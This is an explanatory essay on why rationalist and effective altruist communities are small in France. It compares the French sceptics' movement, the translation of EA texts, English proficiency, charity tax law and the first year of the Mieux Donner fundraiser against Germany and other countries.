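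YouTube gave the sceptics a far larger audience. Thomas Durand, a biologist, and a partner known as Vled Tapas started La Tronche en Biais, a pun on cognitive bias, in 2014. Christophe Michel's Hygiène mentale explains how to check sources, test claims and recognise bad arguments. Science4All, by the mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang, covers mathematics but shares much of the same audience. Each channel has a few hundred thousand subscribers, far more than AEF's newsletter. These figures are a poor guide to how many viewers would attend a meetup, since subscribing takes one click and many people presumably follow all three. But if even one subscriber in a thousand would attend, a single channel could supply more people than French rationalist groups have ever gathered at one event.

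### Testing dowsers and forecasting AI

The sceptics and the rationalists admire many of the same people and discuss most of the same cognitive biases, but they have different aims. Sceptics mostly examine other people's claims and want to make the public harder to fool, while LessWrong readers are supposed to start with their own beliefs, put a probability on each and change it as evidence arrives.

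An invented example shows how the methods differ. A dowser claims to sense whether water is flowing through a buried pipe, and is right in 15 of 20 blind trials. Someone guessing would do at least that well about 2% of the time. In a test like those Broch organised, the two sides agree on the conditions and the pass mark beforehand. If the mark was 17, the dowser has failed, and the sceptic continues to assume that dowsing does not work, because the burden of proof is on the person making the claim.

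A Bayesian, meaning someone who reasons with Bayes's rule for updating probabilities, has to begin with a number. Suppose they think there is one chance in 10,000 that the dowser can really get 75% of the answers right, and that otherwise the dowser is guessing. The rule is to multiply the starting odds by how much better one hypothesis predicts the result than the other:

(0.75¹⁵ × 0.25⁵) ÷ 0.5²⁰ ≈ 13.7

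The odds rise nearly fourteenfold, from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 730. The Bayesian still doesn't believe in dowsing, but a second run with the same score would raise the odds by the same factor again.

The Bayesian and sceptical methods lead to the same practical conclusion about dowsing, but they diverge on questions that nobody can test in time, such as whether machines will one day escape human control. A Bayesian can assign a probability to that and decide that even a small one justifies a good deal of work. A sceptic who has spent years on failed prophecies may see another extraordinary claim without extraordinary evidence, and wait for its supporters to prove it. Some sceptics do take AI risk seriously, but the habit of placing the burden of proof on those who raise the alarm does not encourage them to.

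The rationalists' habits had led them to take seriously ideas that many sceptics would want to debunk. In the 2022 census, reported in *2022 Survey Results*, the median respondent gave a probability of 0.1% to the existence of anything supernatural, an answer that members of AFIS would accept. But the median respondent also gave 11% to the idea that we live in a simulation and 10% to cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, and expected a technological singularity around 2043. Yudkowsky had anticipated the quarrel in a 2010 essay, "Undiscriminating Skepticism". He argued that rejecting astrology or UFOs is poor evidence of good judgement, because people can do it just by scoffing at whatever their friends find strange.

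Politics may also have kept the two apart. Langevin and Frédéric Joliot-Curie, both leading members of the Union rationaliste, joined the Communist Party in the 1940s, and much of the French sceptics' movement is still on the left. In the LessWrong censuses of 2022 to 2024, between a quarter and a third of those who chose a political label called themselves libertarian, a position with very few followers in France. But about half of the respondents were American, and the French ones may well have answered differently.

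### Lê Nguyên Hoang

Hoang is the clearest example of someone combining the two sets of ideas in French. After a doctorate in Montreal and a period at MIT, he worked on science communication at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. His book *La formule du savoir* (2018) argues that Bayes's rule is the right foundation for all knowledge. It accepts that no computer could do the full calculation, and explores how people and machines can approximate it. A French reader could learn from it much of what LessWrong's founding essays teach about probability. Hygiène mentale has also covered Bayesian reasoning, so the idea reached the core of the sceptics' audience.

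Hoang then turned to AI safety. In *Le fabuleux chantier* (2019), he and the computer scientist El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that making AI "robustly beneficial" was urgent and that far too few people were working on it. The rationalists would have agreed, but while Yudkowsky worried mainly about future machines, Hoang and El Mhamdi gave a great deal of attention to the algorithms that already determine what billions of people watch. In their view, an algorithm that recommends whatever keeps viewers on the site optimises for the wrong goal on a vast scale.

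Tournesol, the project Hoang co-founded to deal with this problem, asks volunteers to compare two videos at a time and say which one YouTube should recommend more widely. They can also compare the videos on criteria such as reliability and importance. The software estimates a score for each video from these comparisons and limits each contributor's influence, so that a small group of manipulators can't take over the rankings. The project tackles in practice, on a small scale, a problem that AI safety researchers often discuss in the abstract, which is how to give a machine goals that reflect many people's judgement when they disagree and some are dishonest.

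Viewers of Science4All could therefore learn about Bayes and AI safety without visiting LessWrong or speaking English, and Hoang could offer a French project to those who wanted to get involved. This is some evidence that French sceptics were open to these subjects when someone they trusted explained them. It also shows how interest in AI safety could grow in France without bringing anyone new to the Paris meetup.

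### Did the sceptics take the rationalists' place?

Nobody seems to have asked French sceptics whether they know LessWrong, or French LessWrong readers whether they ever belonged to a sceptics' group. The idea that *zététique* took rationalism's place in France is therefore a conjecture, and the indirect evidence for it is mixed.

The timing fits fairly well with the idea that the sceptics' movement may have drawn people who would otherwise have found rationalism. In 2013 LessWrong's list had no regular meetups in France or Germany. By 2026 Germany had 14 meetup cities and France had five. The French sceptics' channels won most of their audience between those years. A student in Lyon who became curious about cognitive biases in 2016 could find hours of good material in French, with a lively community in the comments, and had little need to look for an American forum. The word *rationalistes*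 was also likely to make people in France think of Langevin's association or of Descartes.

Other countries are harder to reconcile with the idea that sceptics' groups used up the supply of potential rationalists. American sceptics have had a national organisation since 1976, and the German and Dutch sceptics founded theirs in 1987, yet all three countries have more LessWrong readers per head than France. In the United States, sceptics and atheists may even have brought people to rationalism. When the 2024 census asked people who had come from another website to name it, two of the 18 or so who answered named Common Sense Atheism, making it one of the most frequent answers. These are tiny numbers, but there should be few such people if the idea is right. The French movement could still be a special case because of its success on YouTube.

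The census is a more serious problem for the conjecture. If the sceptics had drawn away most of the French people who might have liked LessWrong, France should have very few readers, but it has about two thirds of the German rate. The sceptics could account for the gap, but the difference in English proficiency would be enough to explain it. France more clearly lacks local groups, and the sceptics' movement could be partly responsible for that. The people who would have organised meetups may already have been running sceptics' evenings or YouTube channels.

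*Zététique* has been strong in Grenoble and Nice, so a link between the sceptics' movement and rationalist meetups might show up there. Grenoble had an ACX meetup in spring 2026, while Marseille, a much larger city, had none. Nice, where Broch taught for decades, was on neither of the two latest meetup lists. Two cities are too few to establish a link or rule one out, especially since a single volunteer is enough to put a city on the list.

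## Translating effective altruism into French

Effective altruists have been translating their texts into French since at least 2015, and by 2023 Open Philanthropy was paying professional translators. French readers of LessWrong, however, have had to read it in English.

### What French readers could read, and when

The first long text in French came from Switzerland. Effective Altruism Geneva's *Effective Altruism Le manuel francophone* (2015) translates a handbook of blog posts and short articles that Ryan Carey had edited in English. It begins with Singer's drowning child, moves on to charities, careers and the prevention of human extinction, and ends with profiles of eight organisations, including Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

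The translation was rough. The Geneva group left the movement's name in English throughout, along with terms such as "cost-effective". According to the introduction, Yudkowsky describes how the human mind comes to believe that we will be poor if we make the right altruistic decisions, which is presumably a mistranslation of a statement that people are poor at making such decisions.

Volunteers also translated essays one at a time. By 2023, EA France listed five, including a piece on the eradication of smallpox, an introduction to longtermism (the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority) and Scott Alexander's essay on efficient charity. The Geneva group had already translated Alexander's essay under a different French title, but EA France's list does not include the group's handbook.

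Singer's *The Life You Can Save*, about what people in rich countries owe to the poor, came out in French in 2009 as *Sauver une vie*, before the effective altruism movement had a name. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed in 2017, three years after the English edition. Singer's book about the movement itself, *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015), came out in French as *L'altruisme efficace* only in 2018, after *Superintelligence*.

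In 2023 EA France still called *L'altruisme efficace* the only French book on effective altruism, presumably because Bostrom's book is about AI and Singer's earlier one is about poverty. If that was right, French readers could read MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* (2015) and *What We Owe the Future* (2022) only in English, along with *The Precipice* (2020), Ord's book on the risk of human extinction. *L'altruisme efficace* discusses extinction only in a short chapter at the end, so a French reader who relied on bookshops would have had little idea how much the movement's priorities had changed.

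The 2023 project was meant to fill such gaps with 16 articles totalling about 67,000 words. EA France left out books because it would have had to negotiate with publishers. It paid professionals because it feared that poor translations would put people off, especially if it approached established institutions as well as students. Ten candidates took a paid test: seven members of the Société Française des Traducteurs, two agencies and one effective altruist from outside the French community. Each translated 500 words about expected value, the average of an action's possible results weighted by their probabilities. Three people from EA France marked the anonymous copies and picked the best two. One winner, from an agency that charged about three quarters of the independent translators' rate, then did such weak work that editing took much longer than planned.

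The translators also adapted the texts by converting dollars into euros, replacing "the average American" in examples, and giving the number of farmed animals in France instead of the United States. Six of the 16 articles are about existential risk, AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons, climate change or the importance of the present century, and only a few are mainly about giving to charity. EA France chose no articles on animal welfare because it already had plenty in French.

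Two other French translation projects were under way at the same time. Théo Knopfer was in charge of translating the 80,000 Hours career guide, and Baptiste Roucau was in charge of translating a newer edition of the movement's handbook. Open Philanthropy paid for both. In August 2022, it had advertised for bilingual people to translate material on AI safety and related subjects into various languages. EA France kept a shared list of who was translating what, and started a glossary to keep French terms consistent across translations.

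### The argument for waiting

In 2018, Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours advised against most translation of effective altruism material. *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* grew out of his research on China, and one of his main worries was what he called lock-in, meaning that early messages are hard to correct. 80,000 Hours had once been associated with earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate more. Many people still thought this was its main advice, although the organisation had since said many times that earning to give was usually not the best option. In a country with no existing material, the movement could avoid repeating the mistake.

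Vocabulary was another difficulty. The first Chinese term for effective altruism implied a great deal of self-sacrifice and sounded like a foreign political ideology. One possible term for existential risk was very close to the title of a computer game. French poses milder problems. *Altruisme* is not an import, since the French philosopher Auguste Comte coined it in the nineteenth century. *Charité* is harder to use because it sounds religious and slightly condescending, which "charity" mostly no longer does in English. Both French versions of Alexander's essay have *charité* in the title.

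Todd also thought that a few committed people were worth more than a large audience. Someone who gives 20% of their income instead of 2%, and whose money or work does ten times as much good, has a hundred times the impact. He therefore wanted organisers to begin with friends, friends of friends and people with useful expertise. Once they had about 100 members, they could write and test material on these members before publishing it, preferably as books or podcasts. Ideally the material would be new, and Todd suggested imagining what MacAskill would have written if he had been Chinese.

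David Moss replied that most of this was an argument against publicity rather than translation. He knew leaders of small groups who only wanted something their members could read. Without translations, those members would struggle through English texts or have none at all. Moss added that if Todd was worried about distortion, a faithful translation was safer than asking people around the world to write their own version. And because the movement would keep revising its ideas, there would always be a reason to wait a few more years. Todd answered that in practice people who translated a book or built a website nearly always wanted to release it widely.

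Jan Kulveit, who helped found the Czech association, drew on that experience to argue against waiting. The Czechs had given the press a very short message, translated a few articles, and conveyed the rest at conferences. Kulveit thought that relying on personal contact alone made the right people less likely to hear of the movement. He also thought that people who could adapt it to a new country could just as well found a company or do machine learning research, and might lose interest while waiting for permission. Todd noted that the Czech founders had included a former head of Harvard's effective altruism group and several LessWrong readers, so they already had the experienced core he was recommending. He later conceded that he might have been too negative about smaller countries with similar cultures, and became more favourable to expansion in general.

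The French case gives little support to the fear that an early translation will fix a movement's vocabulary for years. The Geneva handbook did not have this effect, as French organisers say *altruisme efficace* and EA France drew up its list as though the handbook had never existed. Few people read the handbook, so it could do little damage. Singer's book is more likely to have had a lasting effect, since for years it had almost no competition on the French market. But Germany has more members per head than France, even though its organisers had trouble with early translations. Those translations may have hurt the movement's reputation in Germany, but they did not keep it small.

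France came close to following Todd's advice, though mostly because it lacked the means to do otherwise. It had a small group of people who read English, few public materials and, eventually, careful translations of up-to-date articles. By 2025, AEF's online chat had only slightly more active members than the number at which Todd would have started writing. Waiting may have spared the French movement some misunderstandings, but it did not produce what Todd had in mind, a capable team with the resources to expand.

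### Reading, speaking and asking for money

English is most obviously a barrier for people who have never heard of the movement. *EA Survey 2024* offers some indirect evidence of this. Among countries with at least 25 respondents, four of the five with the oldest members on average are mainly English-speaking, and the fifth is the Netherlands. English speakers may have found the movement first and aged since, though this doesn't explain the Netherlands, where many members joined late. If this explanation is right for the other four countries, language delayed the movement elsewhere but did not necessarily keep it small permanently.

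The French should have less trouble following long debates on the EA Forum, because reading is their strongest skill in English. According to 24matins' *Le baromètre du niveau d'anglais à travers le monde* (2026), French test-takers score 81 points lower on average in speaking than in reading on the online test that the language-school company EF uses for its annual country ranking. This gap is one of the widest in Europe. LessWrong's French readers evidently manage to follow discussions in English. However, joining a thread is harder than reading one, and other users don't know that a newcomer who only reads is there.

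Conferences and interviews depend on the skill in which the French are weakest. *Anglais au travail* (Delacroix, 2026) reports that 61% of French people give up opportunities because of their English at work. The figure comes from My English School, which sells lessons and has an interest in finding a problem, but it fits the gap in the test scores. Kulveit thought that people unconsciously treat fluent English as a sign of intelligence, and that they tend to discount universities outside Britain and the United States and favour applicants they know through friends. Someone from the École polytechnique could therefore do badly in a conversation in London for several reasons at once, and no one could tell how much was due to their English.

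Grant applications are harder to assess, because we would need success rates by country, which can't be worked out from the funders' decisions alone. All three French translation projects won money from Open Philanthropy. But people who run translation projects have excellent English almost by definition, so we can learn nothing from their success about applicants who write it badly or people who never apply.

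Anyone can now have a machine translate a forum thread or correct an application in seconds, and the professional translations arrived at about the same time. If reading and writing English had been holding the French back, their numbers should have grown noticeably in the past few years. AEF expected hardly more people at its 2026 retreat than had come the year before, which is rough evidence that they did not. Talking to a stranger in English at a conference remains almost as hard as before, so spoken English could still be a barrier.

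### Do better English speakers join more often?

France has the lowest score in the European Union in EF's 2026 index of English proficiency, at 530 points. The Netherlands has 609, according to Analist.nl's *Nederland verliest koppositie in Engelse taalvaardigheid* (2026), and Germany, one place above it, has 611. Italy and Spain rank slightly ahead of France, according to Frommer's *Countries Where Travelers Can Get Away with Speaking English*.

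Small differences in the index mean little, because its 2.3 million test-takers chose to take the test. The language researchers interviewed for The Brussels Times' *Are Flemish speakers becoming less proficient in English?* (2026) all warned against reading too much into the results without knowing who the test-takers were. Briefly's *Italy drops to bottom of EU ranking for English language skills* gives Italy 513 points in 2025 and France 539. A year later Italy was ahead of France, which is a faster change than a whole country learning English could produce.

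The table therefore includes an older but representative survey from 2012, in which the European Commission asked people across the EU which languages they could speak well enough to hold a conversation. The last column repeats the earlier figures for the size of the movement, which are upper limits for France, Italy and Spain.

| Country | EF rank, 2026 | EF score, 2026 | Could hold a conversation in English, 2012 | Share of EA Survey respondents, 2024 (percentage points per 10 million people) |
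|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4 | 611 | 56% | 0.8 |
| Netherlands | 5 | 609 | 90% | 3.2 |
| Italy | 31 | above 530 | 34% | under 1.0 |
| Spain | 33 | above 530 | 22% | under 1.2 |
| France | 36 | 530 | 39% | under 0.9 |

Germany and the Netherlands have almost the same EF score for English, yet the Netherlands has nearly four times as many effective altruists per head. The 2012 survey shows a wider gap in English, with 90% of the Dutch and 56% of Germans saying they speak it, but that is only a 1.6-fold difference. Something other than English must account for much of the Dutch lead over Germany, and probably over France too.

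In 2012 France had about 70% as many English speakers per head as Germany. In 2020 it had at most about 70% as many effective altruists per head, and its share of LessWrong census respondents is about two thirds of Germany's. English alone could explain why France is behind Germany, but only if the true figure for effective altruists is close to that upper limit. The match between these percentages may also be partly luck, because the census covers so few people.

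National averages are a crude measure for a movement that recruits mostly young graduates. In France, people aged 21 to 25 have the best English, and the Paris region ranks first among regions, according to 24matins. The top three cities for English are Grenoble, Lyon and Paris. All three had ACX meetups in spring 2026, though their many engineers and students could also explain that. The people most likely to become effective altruists in France are therefore better at English than the country's score implies, and the gap between them and their German counterparts may be smaller than 80 points.

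Software developers seem like a good test of this, since they read English documentation every day whatever their country. The 2023 edition of State of JavaScript, an international survey of web developers, drew 1,323 respondents from France and 1,308 from Germany, according to State of JS's *Démographie*. Relative to population, the French were about 25% more likely to answer. This doesn't show that they are comfortable in English-language communities, because the survey was also available in other languages, and 851 people worldwide answered it in French, compared with 489 in German.

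If all 851 people who answered in French lived in France, then 472 others there answered in another language, presumably mostly English. That figure is a minimum, because some of the French-language answers must have come from Québec or Belgium. The equivalent minimum for Germany is 819, since some of the German-language answers must have come from Austria or Switzerland. Per head, the French minimum is about 70% of the German one. Still, the survey suggests that French developers are eager to take part in an international project when they can do so in French. They had few such chances in effective altruism before 2023.

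### Belgium, Québec and French-speaking Switzerland

Places that share the French language but not the French state could help separate the effects of language from those of institutions. Belgium seems well suited to this comparison because its Dutch and French speakers live under the same national tax law. But its ninth place in the EF index is weak evidence of how well its French speakers know English, because the ranking also covers Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north, which has the highest score of any region in the world. Laurence Mettewie of the University of Namur told The Brussels Times that Flemish children pick up English from subtitled television before they study it at school. French broadcasters usually dub foreign programmes.

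A fair test would compare how often Flemings and French-speaking Belgians join effective altruism. If the French speakers lagged as far behind the Flemings as France lags behind the Netherlands, the French state could hardly explain the gap. The EA Survey reports Belgium as a single country, so its published results don't allow this comparison.

Québec would test the same question from the other direction. Its French speakers live in a country that supplied 4.8% of the survey's respondents in 2024, near English-speaking effective altruists and under a charity system much closer to the British one. Many also speak English, and in the 2021 census 46% of Québec's population could hold a conversation in both languages. If French speakers in Montréal were still as rare in the movement as Parisians, that would suggest that something in French-language culture itself was part of the reason. Canada's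 national figure doesn't show whether they are, because Toronto and Vancouver could easily account for most of the 4.8%.

There is more evidence of effective altruism in French-speaking Switzerland. Effective altruists in Geneva produced a French handbook before Paris had much of a national association, and in 2019 they had money for two full-time organisers. Language did not prevent this, but Geneva has many international organisations whose staff work in English, and most Swiss respondents to the survey grew up abroad. Switzerland as a whole came 27th in the EF index, nine places above France, with a gap of 70 points between reading and speaking, according to Corriere del Ticino's *La Svizzera sale al 27° posto nella classifica dell'inglese* (2026). The Swiss therefore share much of the French difficulty with spoken English.

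Some of the French effective altruists in Switzerland presumably joined after they moved, which would mean that French people are not particularly resistant to the movement once they live near an active group. Others may have already been members who moved for jobs that France couldn't offer. Donors are easier to compare between the two countries than members, because they don't need good English or a job in the movement, and Mieux Donner's fundraisers approach them in French in both.

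## Raising money for effective charities: Don Efficace and Mieux Donner

Mieux Donner works in a country with a reputation for low private giving. The usual explanation starts with the Revolution. In June 1791 the deputy Isaac Le Chapelier persuaded the National Assembly to ban associations of workers and employers. He told the deputies that nothing should come between each person's private interest and the general interest, and that the nation should provide work for those who needed it and relief for the infirm. People still blame low giving on the same suspicion of private bodies that claim to act for the public, and the same belief that helping the poor is the state's job.

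Under Napoleon's penal code of 1810, any association of more than twenty people needed the government's permission. The law of 1 July 1901 let citizens form an association just by declaring it. The republicans who wrote it feared that Catholic orders would accumulate land and money, so an ordinary association could collect dues but could not accept a legacy unless the state had recognised it as serving the public. French law did little more to help charities grow until late in the century, while American donors had been deducting their gifts since 1917. An act of 1987 first defined foundations in French law, and Parliament raised the tax relief on gifts in 2003 and again in 2005.

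Pierre Rosanvallon, however, argued in *Le modèle politique français* (2004) that the doctrine of 1791 was always stronger in theory than in practice, because governments kept finding that they needed organised groups. Jean-Luc Marais's *Histoire du don en France de 1800 à 1939* (1999) traces gifts and legacies through a period when the usual account would predict few. A public appeal that raised over two million francs paid for the building of the Institut Pasteur, which opened in 1888. The legal history probably explains the shortage of large French foundations better than it explains whether ordinary people make small donations. Germany had around 25,000 foundations in 2022, several times as many as France. The shortage matters for effective altruism because the movement has depended heavily on a few very large donors.

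### How much the French give

*Evolution de la collecte en 2024* (2025), by France générosités, the association of French fundraising charities, puts giving in 2022 at €9.2 billion, including €5.4 billion from individuals. The table compares the figure for individuals with estimates for Germany (from the German Donations Council's consumer panel), Britain (from the Charities Aid Foundation, or CAF) and the United States (from Giving USA). The last column comes from CAF's *Gross Domestic Philanthropy* (2016), which tried to make figures for 24 countries comparable.

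| Country | Giving by individuals, 2022 | Share of GDP, 2022 | Share of GDP, CAF (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | €5.4 billion | 0.2% | 0.11% |
| Germany | €5.7 billion | 0.1% | 0.17% |
| Britain | £12.7 billion | 0.5% | 0.54% |
| United States | $319 billion | 1.2% | 1.44% |

The French clearly give much less than the British, and several times less than the Americans. Whether they give less than the Germans depends on which figures are used. The 2022 figures understate German giving because the German panel leaves out gifts above €2,500, while CAF's older figures put Germany ahead. Either way the difference is small, so a general reluctance to give can hardly explain why Germany has more effective altruists per head than France.

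Fondation de France, the country's best-known grant-making foundation, reports that 44% of French respondents to an international survey gave money in 2025, down from 46% in 2024. Giving money is less common across Europe than in other regions, not only in France. According to CAF, which publishes the survey, 43% of French respondents said they limited their giving because of what they could afford. The sums are modest. *Dons aux associations*, a written question to the government by Marchio, cites a 2025 poll in which the average person had given €222 over twelve months, and only €159 in the far north of the country.

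Most of Europe doesn't fit the common claim that Protestant countries give more, though the United States and Britain do. In CAF's 2016 comparison, Catholic Italy gave 0.30% of GDP, the same as the Netherlands, and Catholic Ireland gave 0.22%, more than Germany, Sweden or Finland. Lutheran Norway gave 0.11%, the same as France. Spain, at 0.05%, is the only one of these countries that fits the claim.

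The figures also depend on how people fund their churches. More than a quarter of American giving goes to religious bodies, while German churches collected some €13 billion in 2022 through church tax, which doesn't count as giving. That is over twice what the panel recorded in gifts. Religion seems to play a smaller part in giving in France than elsewhere. CAF found that 15% of French respondents named it as a motive, against 33% worldwide. This may reduce the total given, but people who give for religious reasons are not an obvious audience for a list of cost-effective charities.

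Low trust is another possible explanation. In international surveys, only about a quarter of the French say that most people can be trusted, compared with more than half of the Dutch. Yann Algan and Pierre Cahuc wrote a well-known book about this, *La société de défiance* (2007). In a survey of 4,000 people in France, the research group Destin Commun (2022) found that 63% of those who give to a charity also tend to help their neighbours, compared with 45% of those who don't give. This is only a correlation, and people who have lived in one place for a long time might do more of both. Norway again doesn't fit the explanation, because Norwegians are among the most trusting people in the world but, on CAF's figures, give no larger a share than the French.

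Trust may have more influence on which charities the French support. In 1996 the national audit court found that the ARC, then the country's leading cancer research charity, had spent less than a third of its money on research, and its president later went to prison. Since then French charities have worked hard to show that they spend money honestly. *Baromètre de la générosité 2025* (Loucif, 2026) found that 82% of donors give repeatedly to the same charities. A newcomer recommending an unfamiliar organisation in London has to compete with that loyalty.

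### What a gift costs the donor

The French state gives donors a generous tax reduction. According to Fondation de France's *Tax deductions*, a French resident can take 66% of a gift off their income tax, on gifts of up to 20% of taxable income, and can carry any excess over to the next five years. A gift of €100 therefore costs €34. Someone with a taxable income of €40,000 can claim on up to €8,000 a year, twice what they would give under Giving What We Can's pledge of a tenth of income. The pledged €4,000 would cost them €1,360 after the reduction.

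French donors subtract the relief from the tax they owe, so the rate is the same for everyone who owes enough tax. German donors subtract the gift from their taxable income instead, so someone whose top rate is 42% pays €58 for the same €100 gift. Roughly half of French households owe no income tax and therefore get no relief.

Donations to charities that feed, house or care for people in difficulty qualify for a higher rate of tax relief, 75% (Lyall, *French tax relief*, 2026). A donor can save at most €1,500 at this rate, by giving €2,000 (MoneyVox, *Réduction d'impôt de 1 500 euros*, 2026).

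The tax relief depends on the charity. For €100 after tax, a donor can give €400 to a soup kitchen, €294 to an ordinary qualifying charity, or €100 to a charity that doesn't qualify. A foreign organisation that doesn't qualify must therefore do about three times as much good per euro as an ordinary qualifying charity, and four times as much as the soup kitchen, to be an equally good use of the donor's money. Loucif reports that 84% of French donors know about the relief, and that 62% of those say it encourages them to give.

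### *Intérêt général* and Don Efficace

Donors need a charity to have *intérêt général* (general interest) status. A charity has this status if its activities are non-profit, nobody who runs it has a financial stake in it, and it doesn't serve a restricted circle of people. It must also work in one of the fields that the tax code lists, such as humanitarian aid, education or science.

Don Efficace, the older of the two French fundraising organisations, has spent much of its time on these rules. Its *Procedure to allow donations to European organizations to be tax-deductible in France* explains that foundations get the status automatically, because the authorities check them before they are created. Associations decide for themselves whether they meet the conditions and issue tax receipts without prior approval. The state checks that decision only if it audits the association or one of its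 donors. Local sports clubs and lobbies for a single profession don't qualify, because they serve their own members.

Most of the charities that effective altruists recommend are American or British. Charities outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) are usually ineligible for French tax relief, because the French authorities want to trace donations to the final beneficiary and need the other country's tax office to help. Within the area, EU law requires France to treat a foreign charity like a French one if it meets the same conditions, but the charity has to prove this in French to officials who have never heard of it.

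Don Efficace thought little of the two official routes. One is Transnational Giving Europe, a network of foundations that lets a donor in one country give to a charity in another and still claim tax relief at home. Its French member, Fondation de France, takes legal responsibility for every gift it passes on and turns away many charities that the network accepts elsewhere. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households and lets them decide how to spend it, is a member of the network, but Fondation de France refused it under a rule meant for sports clubs. The foundation explained in an email to a donor that GiveDirectly passes money to people and families, which it called a restricted circle, and that GiveDirectly chooses them by its own criteria.

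The other official route is to ask the tax authorities for approval. Don Efficace's informal advisers warned against it. One said the authorities always refuse at first, the appeal also fails, and a charity gets approval only by suing and winning. That is one person's account, but others have also complained about the tax offices. An inquiry by the French Sénat in 2025–26 recommended that all local offices apply the same doctrine to these requests and publish the reasons for their rulings.

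Don Efficace therefore looked for a way to act first and be ready to defend itself. Clémentine Bacri worked out the scheme with a law firm, Legicoop. The lawyers examine a European charity and write a letter confirming that it meets the French conditions. A French association then collects the donations, passes them on, and keeps the letter and other evidence for at least five years in case of an audit. The letter reduces the legal risk but can't remove it. The remaining risk falls on the association and its donors, since the foreign charity faces none under French law.

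The lawyers cost about €3,000 and translation €1,000, plus staff time. That is cheap if donors respond. With tax relief, someone who used to give €100 can give €294 at the same cost to themselves, so the extra money from about 21 such donors would cover the lawyers and translation in a single year. This assumes that donors give the whole saving to the charity, and some would surely keep part of it.

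The bigger limitation was the supply of charities. Even with a good solution to the legal problem, French donors would have had few to choose from. Don Efficace counted only four charities based in the area that international evaluators had recommended or funded. It also asked other European fundraisers whether they would use new charities it added to the Transnational Giving network, and all but the Belgians declined.

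### Mieux Donner's first year

Ambitious Impact, a London charity that trains people to start new charities, thought France had room for a second organisation. Mieux Donner would promote the most cost-effective charities whether or not they qualified for tax relief, while Don Efficace would keep looking for ones that did. When Mieux Donner launched, only the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets and has an office in France, could offer French donors a tax reduction. Mieux Donner's founders were Romain Barbe, an industrial engineer who had discovered effective altruism the year before through a book by 80,000 Hours, and Jennifer Stretton, a mountain guide who lived an hour from Geneva.

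The founders completed the training in July 2024 and launched Mieux Donner immediately. They received a seed grant of $95,000, according to the *Mieux Donner* page on Charity Entrepreneurship's website, and hoped to raise €1 million in a year. They reasoned that France has more millionaires than almost any other country, that poor English had kept most of the public from learning about effective giving, and that no one was yet competing for the relevant French search terms.

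The results fell well short of the goals in the June 2024 funding proposal, as the table shows. Counterfactual donations are those that donors would not have made without Mieux Donner's work.

| | Ambitious goal | Minimum goal | First year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised | €1,000,000 | €150,000 | €175,823 |
| Individual donors | 700 | 150 | about 200 |
| Counterfactual donations | – | – | €112,527 |
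| Counterfactual donations per euro spent | 4.07 | 1 | 1.99 |

The third figure rests on the founders' own best guess that 64% of the money was counterfactual, up from the 50% Mieux Donner had assumed beforehand. At 50%, the estimate would have been about €1.55 raised for each euro spent. Barbe defended the higher percentage by pointing to Ayuda Efectiva, the Spanish equivalent, whose estimate is higher still. He argues that French and Spanish speakers come across hardly any other organisations that might have prompted the same gift, whereas English speakers come across many.

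Unpaid work also contributed a good deal to the two-to-one ratio. Mieux Donner had budgeted $135,000 and spent $59,000. Stretton took a reduced salary, kept working as a mountain guide, and was unpaid at Mieux Donner from March 2025. If the organization had spent its full budget, the same donations would have fallen slightly short of its costs, although a larger team would presumably have raised more.

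The average donor gave nearly €900, about four times what the average French person gives to all charities in a year. Fourteen people, most of them from the effective altruism community, took the 10% pledge through Mieux Donner, against a target of 20. The founders had expected active members of the community to be among their main donors, but these members were not wealthy, and they preferred to give to small animal welfare groups or French AI organisations that weren't on the platform. Most of the money came from outside the community, with much larger sums coming from people on the edge of the movement, some of whom had read Peter Singer years earlier and never joined anything.

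These donors are hard to reconcile with the view that effective altruism has almost no audience in France. They would not have appeared in the survey of members or the association's online chat. Mieux Donner was able to find them because it asked for something easier than membership. It at first considered hiding its connection with the movement, but met very little hostility once it was open about it.

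Personal outreach often worked. Stretton's massage therapist filled 20 places at an event on effective climate action, and a session that taught supporters how to post about their own donations worked well. Small business owners were willing to give through their companies, especially those in Stretton's circle who already set aside 1% of their sales for the climate. Google advertisements failed, as LinkedIn and Instagram advertisements later did for the Paris summit that autumn. One social media post reached 120,000 views and the rest stayed below 20,000, but all this publicity brought in few donations. The newsletter had 489 subscribers instead of the 1,000 the founders wanted. The website did better, with 14,000 visitors a month.

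### The founders' reasons for the shortfall

Barbe and Stretton thought their target had been too high from the start. They had taken it from Ambitious Impact, which benchmarked its estimates against existing organisations and assumed that a trained newcomer would grow faster. In their view, forecasts based on countries such as Germany and the Netherlands were bound to be wrong for France, because France has a weaker culture of giving and fewer effective altruists.

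This explanation is plausible for the Netherlands, where giving as a share of GDP is nearly three times that of France, according to CAF's figures. It is less convincing for Germany, where the share is about the same as in France. The founders had also argued the opposite at the launch, citing France's high total of private donations compared with other major European countries as a reason to start there. The smaller number of effective altruists is a better explanation, though a limited one, because members provided so little of the money.

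Timing was another reason. Mieux Donner opened in July and had only a few months to find an audience before December, when the founders say around 40% of donations arrive. MoneyVox's figures for France are 23% in December and 41% for the end of the year as a whole, so the founders may have confused the two. The poor timing must have lost them some donations, but money came in faster after February. Stretton and Barbe (2025), in *Mieux Donner is hiring a Director of Communication (French speaker required)*, reported €97,129 by 21 February. Another €79,000 came in over the following four months or so, when few people think about charity. If timing had been the main problem, donations would have slowed in the spring.

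The founders point out that their target had no precedent. They learned only afterwards that no effective giving organisation had reached €1 million before its second giving season, and that only two had done so by the end of that season. The €176,000 raised is therefore weak evidence about France in particular. Any new fundraiser starts without a list of donors, and most people need to hear of a charity several times before they give.

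The German organisation Effektiv Spenden is a fairer benchmark than the €1 million. Mieux Donner's launch announcement puts Effektiv Spenden's first-year results at €350,000 in Germany and €1.2 million in Switzerland. The German figure is €4.20 per thousand people, compared with €2.60 in France. The French rate is about 60% of the German one, close to the ratio for LessWrong readers and to the upper limit of the ratio for effective altruists. The three ratios may be similar by coincidence, but they suggest that whatever makes France lag behind Germany affects readers, members and donors to much the same degree, so French donors are unlikely to be a special problem.

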